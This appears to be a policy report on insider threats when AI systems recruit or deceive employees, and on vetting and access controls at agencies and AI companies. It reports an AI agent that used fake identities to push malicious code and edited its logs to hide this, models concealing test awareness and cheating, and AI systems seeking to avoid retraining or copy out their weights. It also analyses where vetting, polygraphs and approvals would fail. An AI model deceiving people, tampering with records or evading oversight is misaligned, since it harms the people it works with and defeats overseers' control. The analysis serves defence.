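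The clearance decision comes too early to catch any of the three, because none had met an AI recruiter when they applied. Foreign spies recruited after hiring also get through, but some have relatives or old contacts abroad that an investigator could find. If the analyst had already been attached to the chatbot when she applied, her interview might have revealed it. ClearanceJobs notes that investigators may ask about "any contacts that could present a vulnerability", which covers more than foreigners. She would still have to think of the chatbot as a contact that made her vulnerable.

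Record checks are most likely to catch the planner, because his fees pass through a bank, but ordinary freelance work produces the same deposits. Investigators can also look at what employees post in public. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance* lists a directive on collecting publicly available social media information. The analyst may have posted that AI systems deserve protection, but many loyal people may have posted the same thing, and her evening conversations are private.

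Colleagues might learn more, because the analyst may want to persuade them, as Blake Lemoine tried to persuade Google's executives. DCSA is matching its data on employees to two existing tools, one for assessing workplace violence and one for terrorist radicalisation, according to MeriTalk's *DCSA Leader Leveraging AI for Early Detection, Intervention*. The radicalisation tool might pick up the analyst's growing commitment to a cause, but it is based on research into terrorists, not people attached to chatbots. Neither tool seems likely to flag the planner or the technician.

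Computer monitoring loses the least effectiveness against an AI recruiter, because the analyst and the planner have to open the same files as any other spy. But investigators may misread what they find. The Department of Defense's *Countering Espionage, International Terrorism, and the Counterintelligence (CI) Insider Threat* (2012) directs counterintelligence work at foreign intelligence entities and terrorists. If investigators confirm that the analyst copied files but find no foreign contact, they may treat her as a lone leaker. The chatbot could then keep having similar conversations with her colleagues.

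The technician's change is part of his normal job, so monitoring may not flag it. During AISI's tests, an agent tried to deceive a software maintainer with a similar request, which he refused with help. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes how Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent argued with Demir, then used a second false identity to claim that another user had reviewed the code and found it helpful. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI system, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He settled his doubt by running the code in an isolated environment, with help from a different AI model.

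Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reported that security specialists responded by warning about approval processes that depend on one person's judgment. A second reviewer would not help if the agent could also pose as that reviewer. The technician's employer would need to confirm both reviewers' identities and have someone test the change.

### Whether the polygraph questions fit

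ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020) limits screening polygraphs to national security matters. The Department of Defense's *Polygraph and Credibility Assessment (PCA) Procedures* (2010, last amended 2020) lists what the department's examiners may cover in a counterintelligence test.

The questions on foreign contacts would miss all three employees. The questions on spying include one about whether anyone has ever approached the examinee to spy, but the planner thinks a company approached him to write reports, and the analyst thinks she is protecting the chatbot.

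The questions on mishandling secrets fit much better. They cover deliberately taking classified material out of approved premises, storing it elsewhere and giving it to "any unauthorized person". A chatbot is not a person, but the analyst broke the rules by taking the test results home, no matter who or what received them. The planner would also have to lie about his latest report.

The sabotage questions cover deliberately putting malware on a government computer or manipulating one without proper authorisation. The technician acted in good faith, so he could truthfully answer no.

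All these questions concern things people have done or known about. If the analyst took the test a month before she copied anything, she could answer every question truthfully, even if she already cared more about the chatbot than about her job. Government rules also limit what an examiner could ask about her opinions. The Department of Defense forbids questions about political beliefs and lawful affiliations unless they are directly related to the investigation. The Energy Department's rules, reproduced in FindLaw's *Topics within the scope of a polygraph examination*, are stricter. Its examiners may not probe a person's "thoughts or beliefs", or ask about conduct that has no counterintelligence implications with "a defined foreign nexus". They could ask about leaked secrets, but arguably not about a close relationship with an American chatbot.

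The polygraph may register only emotional responses (ClearanceJobs, 2018), and it is uncertain whether the analyst would have one when asked about taking documents home, because she believes she did the right thing. She might react weakly if such responses come from guilt. But if they come from fear of the consequences, she might react as strongly as any other spy, since she could go to prison and lose her chance to help the chatbot.

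Ana Montes spied out of conviction and passed her polygraph, but nobody has shown that she passed because of her conviction. Researchers could test whether conviction helps people pass by giving some volunteers a moral reason for a staged theft and others only money, then comparing their polygraph charts. The experiment would not reproduce months of attachment to a recruiter or the threat of prison.

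The polygraph might be more useful after an alert, when an examiner can ask about one suspected disclosure. Chat logs could make a concealed information test possible, because they would contain details that only the person at the keyboard should recognise. This could help identify that person if several people shared an account.

### Signals that disappear and signals that remain

Much of the evidence that has exposed spies in the past is absent when the recruiter is an AI. Harold Nicholson travelled to Singapore to meet Russians, and Aldrich Ames had lunch with a Soviet diplomat before making large bank deposits. None of the three invented employees has to travel, meet a handler or contact a foreigner.

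With an AI recruiter, there is also no foreign intelligence service for anyone to defect from. Graves (2026) recalls in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that a Chinese official helped the Americans find Larry Wu-tai Chin, and that the FBI caught Robert Hanssen only after getting evidence from a Russian source. The closest substitute for a defector would be an employee of the company running the AI who noticed what it was doing.

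Secrecy, money and unusual access can still be signs of an insider recruited by an AI, but not every case shows all three. The analyst hides what she has done and opens files she doesn't need, but nobody pays her. The planner shows all three signs. The technician has no secret and no extra money, so the main evidence is what the agent does with its new access.

The planner's situation could easily occur without an AI recruiter, because foreign intelligence officers already use fake consultancies in the same way. The planner could not tell such an officer from an AI agent acting by itself, and his security office might not be able to either. Any warning the office gives staff about fake consultancies therefore protects against both.

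### Who holds the conversations

Conversations with a chatbot are a new kind of evidence. A spy and a human handler may leave no record of what they said to each other, but computers usually store chats. Investigators could use a full log to learn who first suggested breaking the rules and whether the employee understood what she was doing, which could help them distinguish a recruited insider from a deceived one.

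The technician's employer runs the network on which the agent contacted him, so it can keep the messages, but it also has to read them in time. AISI's tests involved more than 212,000 messages, according to Mitchell, and staff noticed the unauthorised activity only on its fourth day, from network traffic rather than the messages. AISI could then reconstruct what had happened by searching its transcripts. It is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test.

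The analyst's conversations are in a private account, so her agency would need her consent, the chatbot company's cooperation or a legal order to read them. Such logs can become evidence. In October 2026 federal prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports that, according to prosecutors, someone used a chatbot account associated with his spouse to ask how to build and conceal such a device. The charges are unproven. OpenAI found the recorder in a physical sweep of the room, not by reading the chats.

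The agent that hired the planner might run on a computer that neither his employer nor a cooperative company controls. The employer may then have no log to request and no way to switch the agent off. It would have only its own computer records and whatever the planner or his colleagues reported. It could block the agent's messages at work, but the planner could still receive them at home.

An agency could try to find recruits early by requiring all cleared staff to hand over their private chats, but this would be far more intrusive than checking their credit records. ClearanceJobs notes that companion platforms collect personal conversations, location data and records of emotional interactions. If a foreign service obtained the resulting archive, it could also use it to find people to blackmail.

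### Examining the recruiter

Investigators could also examine an AI recruiter in ways they can't examine a human handler. Graves, who writes about AI systems that intelligence agencies use, points out that an agency can pause, copy and interrogate such a system. If the chatbot company still had the version that the analyst used, investigators could give copies the start of her conversation and count how many went on to ask for secrets. They could then vary her job or opinions to see what made the request more likely.

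The copies might behave differently if they recognized the test. Graves describes a tool that Anthropic uses to translate some of a model's internal activity into words. Its output suggested that two Claude models did not always say when they thought they were being tested, and that one had considered how to avoid detection while cheating on a training task. Investigators who relied only on a model's answers could miss the behavior they were looking for.

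Rare behavior is hard to find even in a model that behaves the same in tests as in real use. Suppose a chatbot recruits someone in 1 conversation in 100,000. Testers would need about 300,000 realistic conversations for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. About 1.3 million people have used the military's own AI platform. If each of them had one conversation with this chatbot, it would recruit about 13.

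Even so, there are far fewer widely used AI models than people with clearances, so testing the models is probably a better use of effort than screening millions of employees for signs of attachment. A false alarm about a model also does not ruin anyone's career.

### An invented sum

Each figure in this example is one control's chance of catching a single insider. All the figures are invented, because nobody has measured how often each control catches recruited insiders.

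| Control | Spy run by a foreign service | Insider run by an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance decision | 10% | 2% |
| Polygraph | 20% | 10% |
| Record checks | 10% | 3% |
| Colleagues | 15% | 15% |
| Computer monitoring | 20% | 20% |
| **At least one control, if independent** | **56%** | **42%** |

An insider escapes only if all five controls miss, so the totals are:

Foreign service: 1 − (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80) = 0.56

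AI system: 1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.85 × 0.80) = 0.42

The clearance decision, polygraph and record checks each lose at least half their value, but the total falls by only a quarter because colleagues and computer monitoring are assumed to work as well as before. That assumption is generous in the technician's case. If the first three controls had no chance of catching him, the total would be 32%, and it would be lower if colleagues and software were also worse at noticing an honest mistake.

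The totals also depend on the controls being independent, which they probably are not, because one good deception can defeat several of them. In 2025 a North Korean operative with a stolen identity got a remote job at Exabeam, a security company. He passed a technical test, a video interview, a background check and a right-to-work check, according to TechTarget's *How AI caught a malicious North Korean insider at Exabeam*. Exabeam caught him on his first day because his username was on a list of known threats. This is the company's own account, and Exabeam sells the kind of software it says helped, but the case shows how little several checks may add if they all examine the same false identity.

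Insiders also differ in how careful they are. Suppose half of them are so careful that no control ever catches them, and each control is twice as likely as in the table to catch the others. The average chance for each control stays the same, but the overall chance of being caught falls to 42% for foreign-run spies and 35% for AI-run insiders. In this example, this variation lowers the chance of catching a foreign-run spy as much as replacing the foreign service with an AI system did.

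Controls can also reveal more together than separately, as when a colleague's report prompts someone to read the analyst's computer logs. An office therefore shouldn't use the sum to predict how many insiders it will catch. The sum is useful for showing that the office would depend much more on colleagues and computer monitoring if AI recruiters became common.

### Asking about more than foreign contacts

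The simplest change to vetting would be to ask applicants and employees about relationships with AI systems. A broad question would produce many false alarms. Suppose an AI recruiter is in contact with 5 of an agency's 10,000 employees, and 2,000 employees, including all 5, say they regularly confide in a chatbot. Only 1 in 400 of those who said yes would be in contact with the recruiter. Investigators would have to ask the other 1,995 about conversations that might concern their health or marriages. Some employees would probably lie to avoid this, and would then have a secret somebody could use against them.

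A narrower question would be whether any person or AI system outside the employee's normal chain of command had asked for protected information, access to a system or secrecy about a request. If 60 people said yes, including 3 of the 5, 1 in 20 of them would be in contact with a recruiter. These figures are also invented, but they show why a question about requests is better than one about attachment. It also avoids asking about beliefs, and it would cover the planner, who does not know his client is an AI system.

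The narrower question would still miss anyone who lied, and the technician would probably answer no because the request seemed to come from a colleague. Investigators would also need to allow for harmless cases, since an ordinary chatbot may ask a user to paste in a document for it to summarise.

### Reporting suspicious requests

Employees could report an AI recruiter long before their next interview. ODNI's reporting directive covers attempts to obtain protected information by any means, but not requests to change a system or open a door. Adding "access or action" to that duty would cover a request like the one the technician received. Agency heads could make this change without waiting for a new government-wide rule, because ODNI lets them add their own reporting requirements.

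A rule that applied only to approaches by AI systems would be much weaker. Even Demir, who was suspicious enough to investigate the code, did not realise that the accounts were AI. Employees should report what they were asked to do, and the security office should find out who asked.

The rule would also need to limit what employees must report. If each of 10,000 employees reported one automated message a month and each report took five minutes to read, the office would need about five full-time staff for the reading alone. It would do better to ask for reports only when a request is unusual and involves protected information, system access or secrecy.

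Some employees would hesitate to report an approach because doing so could expose their own mistakes. ClearanceJobs gives the example of someone who uses a chatbot to organise work and gradually enters more detail, believing it harmless, until the agency decides that some of it should never have left its systems. Policies on AI tools also differ between agencies, and many employees don't know the current ones. Punishing every such mistake would probably lead to fewer reports of approaches, so the case for leniency towards deceived employees applies here too.

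### Staging recruitment attempts

An agency could also imitate an AI recruiter and see how its staff respond, much as employers send fake phishing messages. The test would replace one of the guesses in the sum with a measurement. If the agency approached 200 randomly chosen employees and 30 reported it, the reporting rate would be 15%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The agency could then change its training or its reporting form and test another random group.

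The same exercise would be a poor way to identify disloyal people. An employee who answers a fake consultancy may be curious or looking for honest work, and one who keeps talking may be trying to learn enough to make a useful report. Pressing people until they break a rule may create offences that would never have happened otherwise. A long test would also have to imitate friendship and explore personal weaknesses, which would seriously invade employees' privacy even if they had all agreed to testing in principle.

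Repeated tests might also make staff less cooperative. After a few staged approaches, employees may assume that the next strange message is another test and ignore it, or distrust a genuine request from a colleague. The safest test would be short, would never ask for real secrets or a real change to a system, and would report results only for groups. The agency should tell the people it approached soon afterwards and keep the results out of their clearance files. Such a test would measure how many employees report a first approach, but not how many would resist an AI system that had talked to them every evening for months.

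## Vetting staff at AI companies

An AI recruiter would find some of its most useful targets at the companies that build AI. Their employees work with the newest systems every day, often before anyone else. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Some employees also use versions without the usual safety filters.

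A few employees at AI companies can change how a model is trained or copy its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone with a stolen copy can run the model outside the company's control and train away its remaining safeguards. An AI system trying to avoid retraining, or to get a copy of itself outside the company, would need help from these employees.

Most staff at AI companies hold no security clearance. A company can't obtain clearances for them on its own, because a government agency has to sponsor each one, and non-citizens are generally ineligible. The company therefore has to do its own vetting under ordinary employment law.

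### What an American employer may check

A private employer can check an applicant's criminal record, degrees and past jobs, and for some roles, her credit history. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, it needs her written permission before it buys a report from a background-check company, and it must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The employer cannot search the intelligence databases that government investigators use.

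An AI company has less freedom than a security-clearance adjudicator to count an applicant's foreign ties against her. Federal law generally forbids employers to reject people for their national origin, or to reject permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law or a government contract requires citizenship.

Employers have more freedom to monitor staff. A company can usually record what employees do on its own computers, especially if it has told them it does. Unlike an agency with a classified network, it has no general duty to monitor them. It can't normally record private conversations in secret or read an employee's personal chatbot account.

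A June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships include help with vetting staff, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

### The ban on polygraphs

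The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require, request or even suggest that an employee or applicant take a lie detector test. They also can't punish anyone for refusing. The ban covers voice stress analysers and similar devices as well as polygraphs, so it probably also covers software that claims to detect lies from a video interview. The exemptions are narrow:

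| Exemption | Whom it covers | Use to an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Government employers | Federal, state and local staff | None |
| National defense and security | Staff of certain federal contractors, among others, if the federal government gives the test for intelligence or counterintelligence purposes | Only the government can use it |
| Ongoing investigation | An employee reasonably suspected of causing a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage | Possible after an incident |
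| Security firms | Some applicants for guard, alarm and armored-car jobs | None for engineers |
| Drug companies | Some people with access to controlled drugs | None |

A classified contract therefore doesn't allow an AI company to polygraph its own staff, but it may allow the government to test them. The Act exempts counterintelligence tests that the federal government gives to "any employee of any contractor" of the Defense Department, which on a literal reading includes an engineer who works only on the company's public chatbot. In practice, the government has little reason to test someone without sensitive access.

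The exemption for investigations requires evidence against a particular person. A company that discovered a theft couldn't test everyone who had been in the building, the way the Pentagon tested about 50 Joint Staff personnel over a leak. It would have to explain in writing why it suspected any employee it wanted to test. The employee could still refuse, and the company couldn't dismiss him for refusing, or for a bad result, without other evidence. The Act also leaves stricter state laws in force, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, forbids private employers to make a polygraph a condition of employment.

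Some security specialists recommend background, social and financial checks and even polygraphs, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). An American developer that polygraphed all its applicants would break the law. It would probably also gain little, because spies are so rare that nearly everyone the test flagged would be innocent.

### Which insiders the developers plan for

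The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most specific personnel rules. Companies that sign it must protect their most capable models against insiders. The measures include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased weights, and training to recognise and report insider threats. Companies decide how thorough the checks are. Under the code, a model that steals its own weights or sabotages the company's work is also an insider threat.

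American state laws are looser. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and then to follow those plans. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plans.

Developers differ in which insiders they promise to withstand. Anthropic drew the clearest line in May 2025, when it applied a stricter security standard called ASL-3 to a new model. The standard covered "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights and cannot request it. It openly excluded insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it and are the employees most worth recruiting. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, so this may no longer be its goal.

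OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, calls for safeguards "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external) and model misalignment risks". This covers every kind of insider, but it is an aim rather than a tested claim. Google DeepMind's framework refers to security levels devised by RAND, an American think tank. The third level should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

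Outsiders can't easily check how AI companies vet their staff. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report their vetting procedures, security violations and the number of people with each level of access. They recommend reporting this to regulators in confidence, because a published version could show a malicious insider where the gaps are.

Developers are hiring more people to look for insiders. Huxiu, citing the research firm Revelio Labs, counts 33 Anthropic job advertisements related to insider threats in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. OpenAI's rose from 9 to 22 in a year. OpenAI is seeking an investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance to combine computer logs, access records and interviews, much as government insider-threat programs do. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that most such jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, and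 that demand for experienced people exceeds supply.

According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, senior OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve security infrastructure in August 2026. The move followed a summer in which AI agents had acted without authorisation during tests. It is unclear whether a particular incident prompted it, or how much of the work concerns employees rather than agents and outside hackers.

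### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was hidden in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The suspect is Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the main official account, summarises the criminal complaint.

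OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder on about 28 September. The room had no camera, but other cameras in the building had filmed Alfozan near it about six times that month, although he was not authorized to enter. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, according to Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. On 5 October it filmed him entering and checking behind the television. At about the same time, security staff found a second recorder, along with his wallet and identification, in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

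Prosecutors also cite computer records. Alfozan allegedly used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of senior executives. According to The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI*, some prompts about recorders, sent from the chatbot account associated with his wife, contained the unique network address of the device OpenAI found.

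Later filings described his ties to Saudi Arabia. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI venture there. He, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. His lawyers said that he was about to start parental leave and that his wife's permission to stay in the United States was running out. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his entire bond. Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October.

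The case that Alfozan was spying has since weakened. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, illegally intercepting communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors said later that month they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond.

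At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. An engineer may have had good reason to hold some of the trade-secret material, but the recordings of meetings will be harder to explain. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defense plans to ask for a delay.

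He allegedly got technical advice from the chatbot. Nobody alleges that an AI system recruited, directed or paid him, and Tom's Guide notes that nothing in the public filing shows that an AI model designed the device by itself.

The case came from a physical search and cameras, and the computer records mainly supported it afterwards. Vetting would have found little evidence. Alfozan had travelled to and from Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years, but an immigrant with family abroad might easily do the same. The royal's job offer would have been a more specific warning. A cleared employee might have had to report that contact, and an AI company could write a similar duty into its contracts for people with sensitive access.

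### Limiting what one person can do

Researchers who spoke to DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. These controls apply to everyone, including people who turn after they are hired, whereas vetting depends on identifying untrustworthy people in advance.

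| Measure | Against a recruited insider | Against a deceived employee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background check | Finds past trouble or existing ties | No help | People change after hiring |
| Narrow permissions | Confine the damage to her own projects | Same | Her own projects may be the valuable ones |
| Two-person approval | He needs an accomplice or a careless approver | The approver may spot the trick | Approvers stop reading requests |
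| Logs the user can't alter | Help to prove who did it | Help to reconstruct the deception | The harm may already have happened |

Narrow file permissions would be a big change at some developers. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told NDTV that anyone who could open the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI said it invests heavily in security and has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. File permissions would not have stopped a microphone, but a lock that admitted only authorized people to the conference room might have.

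Under two-person approval, the system blocks an engineer from copying a model's weights until a second authorised person approves the request from a separate account. Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among its ASL-3 measures.

Suppose 50 people can approve requests to copy a model's weights, and two of them are recruited insiders. If one of the two makes a request and can choose the approver, he will choose his accomplice. If software picks one of the other 49 at random, the chance of getting the accomplice is 2%. But if loyal approvers carelessly approve one harmful request in five, his total chance of success is about 22%. Most of that risk comes from inattention, so the company would gain more from making approvers check requests properly than from vetting the approvers again.

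**Logs that users can't alter** need to be kept on a separate system run by other people. The system can also add to each entry a code calculated from the previous one, so that if anyone changes an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. AI agents' logs need this protection as well as people's, since the agent in the AISI incident edited its earlier activity to hide what it had done. A company can restrict and record agents and employees under the same rules, but background checks work only on people.

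### Costs to research, trust and dissent

Security slows research down. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. The burden depends on how widely a company applies its controls. If 500 researchers each needed approval twice a day and each request took five minutes to review, the reviews would occupy about ten people full time. If only copying weights required approval, a few reviews a week might be enough. Narrow permissions can also do less visible harm, since researchers who can't see each other's work may repeat it or miss its mistakes.

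Heavy monitoring can also damage trust. An employee who expects security staff to read her messages may stop telling colleagues about her half-formed worries about a model. Those colleagues are the people most likely to notice if she has come under someone's influence.

Foreign-born researchers could bear most of the burden if companies responded to the Alfozan case by distrusting people with families abroad. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that risk-based vetting would let American developers keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. Companies could do this by basing the depth of a check on what a person can copy or change, rather than where she was born. Limiting access is fairer still, because it doesn't require guessing at anyone's loyalties.

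Whistleblowers are harder to protect. Monitoring software may flag them as thieves, and narrow access permissions may keep them from seeing evidence of a danger. SB 53 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it does not protect everyone who talks to a journalist. A developer could let staff contact a regulator or an independent board through a channel that its own investigators cannot monitor.

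In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, the model that coached a junior researcher was trying to expose a false safety claim. If a chatbot urged a real employee to report such a claim to a regulator and she did, the company would have good reason to investigate the chatbot, but it would still have to deal with her report on its merits.
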